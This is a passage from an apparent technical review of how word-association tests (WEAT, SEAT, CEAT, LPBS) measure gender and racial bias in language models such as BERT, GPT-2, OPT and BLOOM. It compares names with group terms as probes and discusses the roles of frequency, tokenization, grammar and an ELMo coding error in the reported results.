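The results of Meade and colleagues are more favourable to names. They tested BERT, its variants ALBERT and RoBERTa, and GPT-2, and marked which results were significant at 0.01. Before any debiasing, the matched tests came out as follows:

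| Test | Significant with names | Significant with group terms |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family (6) | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Mathematics and arts (7) | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Science and arts (8) | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Race (3) | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Race, shorter lists (5) | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

This supports May and colleagues' claim for a different set of models, but half of the names' lead comes from the career/family test. BERT scored 0.93 on that test with names and 0.09 with group terms. Sentence counts cannot explain a gap that wide, because an effect of 0.09 would need well over a thousand sentences in each list to become significant. In the other four tests, names produced 13 significant results and group terms produced 10. Names gave the higher effect size in 18 of the 20 comparisons, so their advantage was more consistent in effect size than in significance.

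*Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* (2023) ran the six gender tests on seven versions of GPT-2, and its significant results were similarly concentrated in the career/family test. Only three of the 42 results were significant, all on that test with names. But four of the seven versions gave almost identical scores, so they add little independent evidence. The paper's appendix also lists Amy and Joan among the female group terms, which casts some doubt on its group-term results.

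The model version also matters. On the career/family test with names in sentences, Tan and Celis used the smaller BERT in its cased version, which distinguishes capital letters, and it scored −0.74. Meade and colleagues used the uncased version, which scored 0.93. The larger cased BERT scored 0.08 for May and colleagues and −0.57 for Tan and Celis. Differences in software may have contributed, but a choice of version that should be irrelevant to gender can evidently change the score as much as the choice of probe does.

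Many later papers stopped separating names from group terms. Meade and colleagues summarised gender bias as the average absolute effect size over tests 6, 6b, 7, 7b, 8 and 8b, which is 0.62 for BERT. The average is 0.91 for the three name tests and 0.33 for the three group-term tests. After one debiasing method, SentenceDebias, the combined average fell to 0.43 because the name average fell by more than half, to 0.42. The group-term average rose to 0.45, which the combined figure does not show, and two of its three scores now leaned against the stereotype. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) still compares debiasing methods by a single SEAT figure for gender, with a starting value of 0.621 for BERT.

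## A 2022 re-test: names against group terms in five models

The earlier comparisons of names and group terms used different models, templates and software, so it was hard to tell which of these had caused the conflicting scores. Husse and Spitz reimplemented four association methods and ran both probes through each. They tested five models, all now obsolete: ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 from the earlier studies, and OPT and BLOOM, which were new in 2022. OPT is a mainly English model from Meta, while an international group of researchers trained BLOOM on dozens of languages. To save time and money, Husse and Spitz used the smallest versions of both, with 125 million parameters for OPT and 560 million for BLOOM.

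### Four scoring methods

Two of the methods are the versions of SEAT already described, one using the vector of the whole template sentence and the other using only the vector of the inserted word.

The third is the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan introduced in 2021. It replaces templates with real sentences, in this case Reddit comments from 2014. For each word in the test, CEAT draws one comment at random, takes the word's vector in that comment, and computes the effect size d as WEAT does. It repeats this 10,000 times and averages the results:

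combined effect = sum of vᵢ × dᵢ / sum of vᵢ

Here dᵢ is the effect size in sample i, and vᵢ is the inverse of its variance, so noisier samples count for less.

With 10,000 samples, almost any effect is significant. Husse and Spitz found every CEAT score significant except BLOOM's on gender, including GPT-2's score of only 0.03 on the career/family test with names. With eight names on each side, the variance of d due to chance is roughly 2/8, or 0.25, in a single sample. The average of 10,000 samples then has a standard error of about √(0.25/10,000), or 0.005, so a score of 0.03 is about six standard errors above zero. As with SEAT, this precision applies only to the names tested.

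The fourth method is the log probability bias score (LPBS), which Keita Kurita and colleagues proposed in 2019. It uses no vectors. BERT learned by filling in blanks, and LPBS measures how readily it fills a blank with a particular word. For a sentence such as "Amy is a nurse", the tester blanks out *Amy* and records the probability p that BERT gives to *Amy* in that position. The tester then blanks out *nurse* as well and records the new probability, p₀. Comparing the two shows how much the word *nurse* raises the chance of *Amy*, whatever the name's general frequency. For an attribute word a, the score is

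b(a) = log(sum of p over X / sum of p₀ over X) − log(sum of p over Y / sum of p₀ over Y)

The effect size is the difference between the mean of b over attribute set A and its mean over set B, divided by the standard deviation of b over both sets. SEAT divides by the spread among names or group terms, while LPBS divides by the spread among attribute words, so the same effect size means different things in the two methods. Husse and Spitz could apply LPBS only to BERT, because the method does not transfer easily to models that predict the next word.

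### The ELMo coding error

ELMo's scores had puzzled researchers since 2019. Tan and Celis found that only 3% of its gender tests were significant, compared with 73% for the much simpler CBoW. ELMo's word vectors also scored 0.01 on a control test of whether flowers lie closer to pleasant words than insects do, which nearly every other model passes easily.

Husse and Spitz traced this to a mistake in the code of May and colleagues. The function that runs ELMo takes a list of words, but the code gave it each sentence as a single string. The function treated every character as a separate word, so "This is Amy." became a sequence beginning T, h, i, s. Tan and Celis built on the same code and inherited the error.

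| ELMo test, with names for the career and occupation tests | Vector | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | sentence | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Flowers and insects | word | 0.01 | 1.24 |
| Career and family | sentence | −0.38 | 1.38 |
| Career and family | word | −0.10 | 1.41 |
| Gender and occupations | word | −0.27 | 1.21 |

The CEAT results support this explanation. Guo and Caliskan reported 1.31 for ELMo on the career/family test, and Husse and Spitz obtained 1.43 with the same method. After the correction, ELMo went from having the fewest significant results to the most.

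### Career and family against occupations

Husse and Spitz ran two gender tests, each with both names and group terms. The first was the career/family test. The second, which Tan and Celis had introduced with names, compares occupations held mostly by men in the United States, such as *mechanic* and *carpenter*, with occupations held mostly by women, such as *nurse* and *receptionist*. Positive scores are in the direction of the stereotype.

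| Model | Method | Career/family, names | Career/family, terms | Occupations, names | Occupations, terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | SEAT, sentence | 1.38 | 0.55 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| ELMo | SEAT, word | 1.41 | 0.46 | 1.21 | 1.08 |
| ELMo | CEAT | 1.43 | 0.32 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| BERT | SEAT, sentence | 1.05 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| BERT | SEAT, word | 0.47 | 0.18 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| BERT | CEAT | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
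| BERT | LPBS | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 | SEAT, sentence | 0.10 | −0.24 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GPT-2 | SEAT, word | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 | CEAT | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| OPT | SEAT, sentence | 1.29 | 0.39 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| OPT | SEAT, word | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| OPT | CEAT | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| BLOOM | SEAT, sentence | 0.09 | −0.05 | −0.29 | 0.18 |
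| BLOOM | SEAT, word | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| BLOOM | CEAT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Names scored higher in 14 of the 16 comparisons on the career/family test, but in only 5 of 16 on occupations. Counted by model, the results are:

| Model | Career/family: names higher | Terms higher | Equal | Occupations: names higher | Terms higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
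| BERT | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| OPT | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| BLOOM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 |

The sixteen group terms are the same in both tests, so only the attribute words can explain why their scores differ. Averaged over all 16 settings, the group terms scored 0.16 on career/family and 0.70 on occupations, while the names scored 0.62 and 0.56. The names scored higher than the group terms on career/family but not on occupations, mainly because the group terms' score rose so much. The gap on career/family must therefore involve how *man*, *she* and the other group terms relate to words such as *salary* and *wedding*, not just a property of the names.

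The averages for names are harder to interpret because the names changed along with the attributes. The occupation test has 26 names in each list instead of eight, half of them common among African Americans, such as *Jamal* and *Keisha*. The male list keeps seven of the eight career/family names, but the female list keeps only *Amy*. Husse and Spitz did not run the original sixteen names on occupations, so their results cannot separate the effect of the new names from that of the new attributes.

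The choice of group terms seems to have mattered less. For BERT, Husse and Spitz also ran CEAT with a shorter list of *he*, *men* and *boys* against *she*, *women* and *girls*. The scores were 0.22 on career/family and 1.00 on occupations, close to the 0.20 and 0.94 from the longer list.

### How stable the scores are

BERT's score of 1.05 with names on the career/family test is less reliable than it looks. Husse and Spitz list the corresponding figure from the 2019 study, −0.34, beside their own. They say their BERT results diverge slightly from the originals, and suggest that cleaned-up templates and differences in the model are the likely reasons. But a change of sign is more than a slight divergence, and the ELMo error cannot explain it. However, their scores with both names and group terms are close to those that *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* reports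 for another version of BERT.

The surrounding sentence can affect the score as much as the choice between names and group terms. With names in templates, OPT's sentence vectors scored 1.29 on career/family. The score fell to 0.39 when group terms replaced the names, and also when the names stayed but Reddit comments replaced the templates. BERT's score fell from 1.05 to 0.58 when Reddit comments replaced the templates.

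Which biases appear strong also depends on the method. Across the study's eight tests, ELMo's scores from sentence vectors and word vectors had a correlation of 0.84. For BERT the correlation was −0.44, so tests that scored high with one kind of vector tended to score low with the other. The 32 gender comparisons therefore can't be treated as repetitions of one measurement, and a count of wins is only a rough summary.

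BLOOM, the multilingual model in the set, showed almost no gender effect on career/family with either probe. These results are not enough to credit its multilingual training. GPT-2, which learned mainly from English, also scored close to zero with names, and OPT scored 1.29 although it is less than a quarter of BLOOM's size. BLOOM's word vectors also scored only 0.16 on flowers and insects, which was not significant. A method that barely detects a preference for flowers over insects in a model is unlikely to detect its gender stereotypes, so BLOOM's near-zero gender scores are weak evidence that it had none.

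### Race and intersectional groups

Names did much better on the race test, which compares words for European Americans and African Americans. A positive score means that the words for European Americans lie closer to pleasant words. Each cell gives the score for names, then the score for group terms.

| Model | SEAT, sentence | SEAT, word | CEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.37 / −0.03 | 0.58 / −0.11 | 0.46 / −0.06 |
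| BERT | 0.68 / −0.09 | 0.81 / −0.45 | 0.20 / −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.38 / 0.11 | 1.24 / 0.43 | 0.25 / −0.15 |
| OPT | −0.18 / −0.02 | −0.21 / 0.00 | 0.21 / −0.02 |
| BLOOM | −0.29 / −0.15 | 0.25 / −0.04 | −0.04 / −0.04 |

Names scored higher than group terms in 12 of 16 comparisons, including LPBS on BERT (0.43 with names, 0.35 with group terms). Group terms scored higher in three, but only because the names had more negative scores. Names also scored higher in the race tests in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*.

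The weakness may come from these particular group terms. English has few single words for the groups, so the lists use phrases, such as *Greek American* and *Polish American* in one and *Kenyan American* and *Somali American* in the other. These phrases name countries of origin, and a model's associations with Greece or Somalia may have little to do with race in America. The African American list also includes *Egyptian American* and *Moroccan American*, which most Americans would not use for a Black person.

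The words *black* and *white* name colours as well as racial groups. When Husse and Spitz tested BERT with only these two words, the LPBS score was 0.91, twice the score with names, while the CEAT score was −0.22. With one word for each group, the tester cannot tell whether BERT associates pleasantness with white people or with the colour.

The intersectional tests compare white men with Black women, using even longer group terms, such as *Cape Verdean American woman*. Across two tests, names scored higher in 24 of 32 comparisons and group terms in five. The other three, all for BLOOM, were tied to two decimals, although the names and group terms share no words. That could be coincidence, but a copying error in the table seems more likely.

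### The advice on choosing a probe

Husse and Spitz recommend group terms for measuring gender bias. They argue that group terms detect it about as well as names do and bring in less unrelated bias, such as the ethnic associations of a name. They recommend names for race and intersectional groups because adequate group terms are not available.

Their results support the advice on race better than the advice on gender. The two probes give similar results on occupations, but on career/family, following the advice would have given a tester 0.18 instead of 1.05 in BERT's sentence vectors, and 0.39 instead of 1.29 in OPT's. Husse and Spitz also observe that names gave larger significant effects, especially in GPT-2. That holds for race, but on the gender tests GPT-2's highest score with names was 0.15, while group terms reached 0.46 on occupations.

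The recommendation can still be right for gender if the extra effect from names comes from something else, such as age or ethnicity. In that case, the lower score is a better measure of BERT's gender stereotype than 1.05. If group terms instead miss a real stereotype about careers, the higher score is better. Nobody can tell which is true from the scores alone, because the actual strength of BERT's stereotype is unknown.

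### Confusing the probe with the stereotype

The original WEAT uses names to test stereotypes about careers and group terms to test stereotypes about mathematics and science, so the probe and the stereotype change together. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had pointed out this confound in 2020. It was worse in their own experiments, because the texts contained few or no names. Their test of pronoun resolution deliberately refers to people by profession, since a name would give away the gender. Their hate-speech data came from Twitter, where users mostly refer to each other by account handles.

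Husse and Spitz's results show that using names in one test and group terms in another can be misleading. With names for career/family and group terms for occupations, OPT's sentence vectors would have scored 1.29 on both tests, as if the two stereotypes were equally strong. With group terms in both, the scores are 0.39 for career/family and 1.29 for occupations.

Using the same probe for every stereotype removes the confound, but the ranking of stereotypes can still depend on the choice of probe. In BERT's sentence vectors, the career/family stereotype scores higher than the other stereotype with names (1.05 against 0.48) but lower with group terms (0.18 against 0.76). Readers can see this reversal only if a study reports both probes for every stereotype.

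### Later work on word lists

Husse and Spitz wanted to fix association tests, and considered those that use cosine similarity more robust than LPBS. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2022), a survey and comparison of bias metrics, however, found that scores depend heavily on the templates, the word lists and the choice of vectors. It recommended avoiding vector-based metrics and testing fairness in applications instead.

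*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) measured how much the choice of gendered words affects results in models trained, like BERT, to fill in blanks. Cutting the list from 94 pairs to seven common ones, such as *daughter* and *son*, lowered the scores and made a few results lose significance, but changed little else. The choice of template mattered far more. For empathy, the larger BERT scored 2.49 with one type of template and 0.07 with another. The seven pairs are all group terms, so the small effect of shortening the list does not imply that replacing group terms with names would also have little effect.

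Some researchers now routinely run both probes. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, uses group terms and other gendered words for its main analysis. It then repeats the analysis with a list of kinship terms, role nouns and pronouns, and again with a list of only first names, to check that the result does not depend on the choice of words.

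## Why names can give larger effects: word lists, frequency and tokenization

BERT's sentence vectors scored 1.05 with names and 0.18 with group terms on the career/family test. On occupations, group terms scored higher. Several differences between the two probes could explain why names scored higher on career/family, but researchers have tested few of them directly.

Because the same sixteen group terms did well on occupations, a defect that lowers their score on every topic cannot explain the gap.

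### Kinship words among the group terms

*Brother*, *son*, *sister* and *daughter* make up a quarter of the group terms. They probably lie close to *parents*, *children* and *cousins* whatever their gender, because all these words appear in similar sentences. If so, their scores shift towards family in both lists. This increases the spread of scores within each list but leaves the gap between the lists unchanged, so d falls, because it is the gap divided by the spread.

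An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every male term scores +0.10 and every female term −0.10, which gives the maximum d of 1.94. Then lower the two kinship words in each list by 0.30:

| | Male terms | Female terms |
|---|---|---|
| Six other words | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Two kinship words | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Mean of all eight | +0.025 | −0.175 |

The means still differ by 0.20, but the standard deviation rises from 0.103 to 0.169, so d drops to 1.18. The number of splits that score at least as high as the real one rises from 1 to 148 out of 12,870, which gives p = 0.0115, just short of significance at the 0.01 level. This happens even though *brother* still scores higher than *sister*, and *man* higher than *woman*, by as much as before. In the occupation test, the kinship words have no special tie to either attribute set, so d would stay at 1.94.

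The example fits the reversal, but the little direct evidence available is against it. The shorter list of group terms that Husse and Spitz tried on BERT in Reddit sentences has no kinship words, yet using it closed little of the gap on career/family. The comparison is imperfect because the shorter list also drops *his* and *male* and uses plurals, and the gap in Reddit sentences was already small.

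Added spread alone is not enough to explain the much wider gap between names and group terms in BERT's sentence vectors. If the group terms would otherwise separate as well as the names did, the kinship words would have to lie about thirteen standard deviations below the other words to bring d down from 1.05 to 0.18. The kinship words could lower d further by also reducing the difference between the means, which would happen if *brother* and *son* moved further towards family than *sister* and *daughter*. Published effect sizes are not enough to determine whether they do.

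### Chance in the choice of words

Part of the gap may be due to chance in which words were picked. If the eight words in each list were drawn at random from all the names or terms a tester could have picked, d would have a standard deviation of about √(2/8), or 0.5. The difference between two such scores, one for names and one for group terms, would have a standard deviation of about 0.7. BERT's gap of 0.87 is only slightly larger than that.

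Repeating the test on more models does little to rule out chance, because the sixteen names and sixteen terms stay the same and the models learned from overlapping kinds of text. A quirk of *Donna* or *hers* can therefore recur in all of them. Repeating the test with new lists of names and terms would be more informative.

### Extra signals in names

Names signal age, ethnicity and class as well as gender, and people infer much more from them. Researchers who use names to signal race or gender had not examined what else the names convey, so Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of 336 American first names on 26 social and personal characteristics.

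The extra signals that names carry can explain larger effects only if they differ between the male and female lists in the direction of the stereotype. Such a difference raises d, whereas variation within a list, such as age among the women's names in the career/family test, adds spread and lowers d.

Famous people could be one reason that names are associated with the test's career or family words. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, in *You are grounded!*, found that language models tie some given names to particular public figures, even where the context gives no reason to. Sentences that the models wrote after "Donald is a" differed substantially from those for other names. In the career/family test, the men's list includes Bill, Steve and Jeff, the first names of founders of Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. The women's list includes Diana, and *wedding* is one of the eight family words. Princess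 Diana's wedding was one of the most widely watched in history. An association test would count any such associations as gender bias. These four names might therefore raise the score. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by replacing them and running the test again.

### How much gender names share with group terms

If names and group terms carried the same gender signal, a stereotype attached to it should show up with both. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the two signals overlap in four open models from 2024.

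They began with nine pairs of gendered words, such as *she* and *he*, and left out *Mary* and *John* so that no name could influence the result. For each word, they averaged its vectors over 6,000 sentences, half from Wikipedia and half made by swapping in the word's counterpart. They then subtracted the midpoint of each pair and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the pairs differ most. This "gender direction" accounted for 32% to 42% of the variation, depending on the model.

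The next test used 470 American names, ranging from nearly always female to nearly always male. A logistic regression predicted whether most bearers of a name were women, using either the name's whole vector or a single number, its position along the gender direction. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Model | Whole vector | Gender direction only | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 75 | 47 |
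| Mistral 7B | 74 | 68 | 55 |
| OLMo 7B | 77 | 81 | 56 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 66 | 71 | 56 |

A single direction derived only from group terms classified names by gender about as well as the whole vector in Llama and better in OLMo and Phi, probably because a classifier that uses the whole vector has thousands of inputs and only about 330 training names, so it picks up accidental patterns. Most of the gender information that a simple classifier can find in a name therefore lies along the direction that separates *she* from *he*. The accuracy is modest, partly because some names are ambiguous but still had to count as male or female.

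This makes it less likely that the models encode separate gender stereotypes that names detect and group terms miss. However, WEAT and SEAT compare whole vectors, so everything else in a name's vector, not just gender, affects its cosine similarity with *salary* or *wedding*. At least in the four newer models, names and group terms seem to differ mainly in what their vectors encode besides gender.

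A name's position along the direction also depended on the sentence. Describing the person as a nurse moved the name towards the female end, and describing them as a comedian moved it towards the male end. An and colleagues found that these positions only weakly predicted how the models behaved when guessing a person's occupation from a biography.

### Grammar

"This is John" is ordinary English, but "This is he" sounds stiff, and "This is his" describes a possession rather than a person. The names are all one part of speech, whereas the group terms mix nouns (*man*), pronouns (*he*) and words that often serve as adjectives (*male*). The pronouns also do not match one to one, because *her* corresponds to both *him* and *his*. Pronouns normally refer to someone already mentioned in the text, but a three-word template contains no earlier mention of anyone.

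May and colleagues suggested, as one possible explanation for their odd results, that the templates might interact with the inserted words and make a list less coherent. Husse and Spitz's scores give two reasons to doubt that this explains the career/family gap. First, "This is he" is just as awkward in the occupation test, where the same group terms did well. Second, when Reddit comments replaced the templates, so that every word appeared in a sentence someone had written, the group terms scored barely higher on career/family in BERT's word vectors and lower in ELMo's. Noise from the random Reddit sentences could have hidden an improvement, but the group terms still scored high on occupations in both models.

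Husse and Spitz also corrected the grammar of the attribute words in some tests, writing "The spider is lovable" instead of "The spider is love". With this correction, BERT's score fell from 0.63 to 0.41 on flowers and insects but only from 0.93 to 0.91 on race, so bad grammar evidently does not always weaken an association.

### Frequency

Some names appear millions of times in a model's training text and others hardly at all. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied how this affects 3,757 American first names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, all now obsolete. They labelled each name with the gender and the racial or ethnic group of most people who have it, then counted how often it appeared in the models' training text or in the closest available reconstruction.

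Common names are more likely to be in a model's vocabulary as whole words. The table shows how many times the median name appears in Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training text, and the share of names that BERT's tokenizer keeps as a single token.

| Names of | Median count in Wikipedia | Read whole by BERT |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 62% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56% |
| Asian men | 10,102 | 33% |
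| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 33% |
| White women | 5,968 | 31% |
| Asian women | 5,660 | 22% |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 12% |
| Black women | 1,566 | 8% |

Every group of men's names has a higher median frequency than any group of women's names. A tester who picks names without checking how common they are will therefore tend to compare common men's names with rarer women's names.

Wolfe and Caliskan then gave each name its own association score, using the template "This person's name is" followed by the name, and correlated the scores with frequency. In BERT, common women's names leaned more towards family than rare ones did. The correlation between frequency and lean towards career was −0.553 for women's names, so frequency accounted for about 31% of the variation in their ranking. The correlation was −0.333 in XLNet but close to zero in GPT-2 and T5.

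The career/family test uses common names, so in BERT this pattern could make the test's score higher than it would be with rarer names. But the correlations cover only women's names. If common men's names are also more strongly associated with family than rare ones, the two shifts partly cancel in d. Name frequency also varies with race and generation, and the correlations do not control for either.

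The corresponding result for race depends on the word lists used. Among names from minority groups, BERT linked rarer ones more strongly to unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.492 when the lists had 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. With lists of eight words each, the correlation was −0.021.

Frequency also affected how much a name's vector changed with its surroundings. Wolfe and Caliskan took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name Taylor and replaced it with each of the other names. The vectors of rare names varied less from sentence to sentence in all four models. The paper's title attributes this to overfitting, meaning the models tied rare names too closely to the few contexts they had seen. Part of the evidence for overfitting came from comparing each name's vectors across layers of the model, but the comparison contained a programming error. After correcting it, Wolfe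 (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, no longer found a significant relation between frequency and how similar a name's vectors were across layers. The erratum does not affect the correlations with bias.

Frequency is also a problem for group terms, because *he*, *his* and *her* are among the most common words in English, far more common than any name. Wolfe and Caliskan cite earlier research in which frequency distorted BERT's vectors, making words look more or less alike than they are. It is unknown whether this lowers the group terms' career/family score. If it does, the distortion would have to matter less on occupations.

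### Tokenization

If a word isn't in a model's vocabulary, the tokenizer splits it into pieces. BERT's tokenizer keeps *Nancy* whole, for example, while GPT-2's can split it into *N* and *ancy*. When a name is split, the tester has to combine the vectors for its pieces into one, usually by averaging.

At least in uncased BERT, splitting names into pieces cannot explain why names scored higher than group terms on the career/family test. When Husse and Spitz removed words missing from that model's vocabulary, the career/family test lost no words, so the tokenizer keeps all sixteen names whole. The other lists they filtered this way lost at least a third of their words. The log probability method still gave scores of 1.00 with names and 0.38 with group terms in this model.

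Splitting names into pieces matters more for race. In OPT, the word-vector score with European American and African American names was −0.21 when Husse and Spitz averaged the pieces, 0.15 when they used only the first piece and −0.48 when they used only the last. Their conclusion that the method of combining pieces makes no difference to the biases found holds for career/family in BERT, where the scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.48, but not for race in OPT.

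In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) separated the effect of tokenization from the effects of gender and race. They grouped 686 names by gender, by four racial or ethnic categories and by whether BERT's tokenizer represents the name as one, two or three tokens, with up to 30 names in each group. They then compared groups that differ in only one of these respects.

Their test used multiple-choice questions about social situations. In one, Kai makes a wish and truly believes it will come true, and the model has to choose the best description of Kai. The right answer is "a believing person", and it should stay the same if Kai is renamed Nichelle. An and Rudinger generated millions of questions with new wrong answers and recorded, for each name, how often wrong answers containing a particular word misled BERT. When the name was Nichelle, wrong answers containing *violent* misled it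 183 times out of 5,457. This gave each name a list of 736 rates, one for each word.

An and Rudinger tested whether a name's group could be identified from these rates, which would be impossible if BERT treated the groups alike. They averaged the rates of three random names from each of two groups and assigned every name to the nearer average. Accuracy was close to 100% for nearly all pairs of groups, compared with 50% for guessing. The method perfectly separated White and Black women's names that BERT reads in one piece, so race mattered even with gender and splitting held constant. It also separated Black women's names in one piece from those in three, so splitting mattered with race and gender held constant. However, it could not distinguish Asian men's names from Asian women's names when both were in one piece. RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed the same tendencies less strongly.

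An and Rudinger retrained BERT on sixteen times as many questions, with names spread evenly over the groups, but it still treated the groups differently. They concluded that the differences come mainly from BERT's original training on general text.

These accuracies show that BERT handles two groups of names differently. They do not measure stereotyping, or show whether the difference is large or which group it disadvantages. The grouping also does not control for frequency. Names that the tokenizer keeps whole are more common than the rest, so some of the apparent effect of splitting may come from frequency. This is less of a problem when comparing names split into two pieces with names split into three, because those names had similar frequencies.

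The evidence is thinner for chat models. In Bhetwal and colleagues' forced-choice experiment, the names that models picked most often had about as many tokens as the average name, but popularity did affect the choice in most models. However, all the names were among the 500 most popular of their decade, and few of those are likely to be split into many tokens.

### One effect size, several patterns

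Even a reliable d leaves open what the model associates with each group, because it measures only the difference between two groups. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, propose reporting the components as well. Their test has three levels. Level 1 is the usual d. Level 2 takes one target set T at a time and measures whether it leans towards attribute set A or B:

d(T) = (mean of u(T, a) over A − mean of u(T, b) over B) / standard deviation of u(T, x) over A and B together

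Here u(T, a) is the average cosine between the attribute word a and all the words in T. A permutation test shuffles the attribute words rather than the target words. Level 3 gives the four average cosines without dividing them by any spread.

Applied to the GloVe vectors of the original WEAT, the third level reveals quite different patterns behind large effect sizes:

| Groups | Attributes A and B | d | First group with A / B | Second group with A / B |
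|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's and women's names | career, family | 1.81 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.23 |
| Young and old people's names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21 | 0.20 / 0.11 | 0.07 / 0.02 |
| European and African American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.40 | 0.12 / 0.09 | −0.01 / 0.00 |
| Mathematics and arts | male, female | 1.05 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.23 / 0.24 |

The vectors' career/family score of 1.81 comes mostly from women's names, which are much closer to family words than to career words and account for about seven eighths of the difference between men's and women's names. Men's names are almost as close to family words as to career words. At level 2, only the lean of women's names toward family was significant.

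In the age test, both groups lean towards pleasant words, but the young names lean further. In the race test, the African American names lie close to neither attribute. Wolfe and colleagues think these names appeared too rarely in the training text for their vectors to lie near anything. If so, a large d with names can partly reflect how little a model has learned about one of the groups. In the mathematics test, leans of about 0.01 in each direction produced a d above 1.

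A d near zero can be just as uninformative. For the smallest GPT-2, the career/family score with names was 0.08, although men's and women's names both leaned strongly towards career, at 1.31 and 1.30. But the model's vectors point in almost the same direction, so nearly all the cosines were between 0.97 and 0.99. Wolfe and colleagues advise against relying on levels 1 and 2 when this happens.

They used the original WEAT lists, which have no group-term version of career/family, so their results do not compare names with group terms, though the method would suit that comparison well. If kinship words are lowering the group terms' score, then at levels 2 and 3 *man*'s list and *woman*'s list should both lean towards family, and the gap between them should be about the same as for the names.

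### Lists that would separate the causes

To find out which of these causes matter, a tester would need names and group terms that match in frequency, number of tokens and grammar. The basic comparison would use only single-token words as subjects of the same natural sentences, such as "Amy left early" and "The woman left early". This excludes *him*, *his* and *hers*, which don't work as subjects of such sentences, and *she*, which fits but is too common for any name to match. The tester would then run both the career/family and the occupation test on the same names and terms. Husse and Spitz ran both tests only on group terms.

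From there, the tester would change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Change | Result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship words | Add *brother*, *son*, *sister* and *daughter* to the group terms | Their score falls on career/family but not on occupations |
| Extra signals | Replace names matched for decade, race and fame with unmatched ones | The names' score changes |
| Grammar | Move the words from natural sentences to "This is" templates | The group terms' score falls more than the names' |
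| Frequency | Replace common names with rare ones that the model also reads whole | The names' score changes |
| Tokenization | Replace whole names with split ones of the same frequency | The names' score changes |

Reporting the average cosines along with d would show whether a change moved the groups apart or only altered the spread.

The grouping in An and Rudinger comes closest to this design, but it covers only names and does not match them for frequency. Matching frequency requires access to the training text, which the developers of most models do not release, though OLMo's developers have.

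Finding enough words would be harder. With eight words per list, the choice of words alone makes the difference between a name score and a group-term score vary by about 0.7. Reducing that to 0.25 takes 64 words per list. Common American names could fill such lists for White men and women, but An and Rudinger found only twelve suitable Black women's names and eight Hispanic women's names that the RoBERTa and GPT-2 tokenizers keep as single tokens. Group terms are scarce too. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* provides 94 pairs of gendered words to start from, but removing kinship words, object pronouns and words that the model splits would shorten that list considerably.

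## Turkish models in 2024: the pattern reversed in multilingual models

Nearly all the comparisons so far between names and group terms used English. Caglidil, Ostendorff and Rehm (2024), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models*, adapted the tests of May and colleagues to Turkish and ran them on seven models, four trained only on Turkish and three trained on many languages. They report that in the Turkish-only models, names showed gender bias and group terms showed none, which fits the claim made for English in 2019. In the multilingual models, group terms showed more bias than names.

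If the reversal is real, which probe works better depends on the languages a model was trained on. But the evidence for it consists mainly of p-values, and some of the article's statements about them conflict. All seven models date from 2018 to 2020, so the results describe an earlier generation of models.

### What changes in Turkish

Turkish has no grammatical gender, and its pronoun *o* can mean he, she or it. Caglidil and colleagues cite two Turkish sentences, both beginning with *o*, that Google Translate turned into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". The translation system added the genders.

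Turkish has no grammatical gender, which makes attribute words easier to translate. It has one word for *engineer*, *mühendis*, while Arabic has a masculine and a feminine word. *AraWEAT* (2020), an Arabic version of WEAT, uses both so that grammar does not introduce bias.

Group terms are harder to translate because three of the eight in each English list are pronouns. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reprints the male list for the science/arts test: *brother*, *father*, *uncle*, *grandfather*, *son*, *he*, *his* and *him*. The female list has the matching words for women. In Turkish, *he* and *she* are the same word, and so are *him* and *her*. Caglidil and colleagues mention modifying the translated lists but do not explain what they did with the pronouns.

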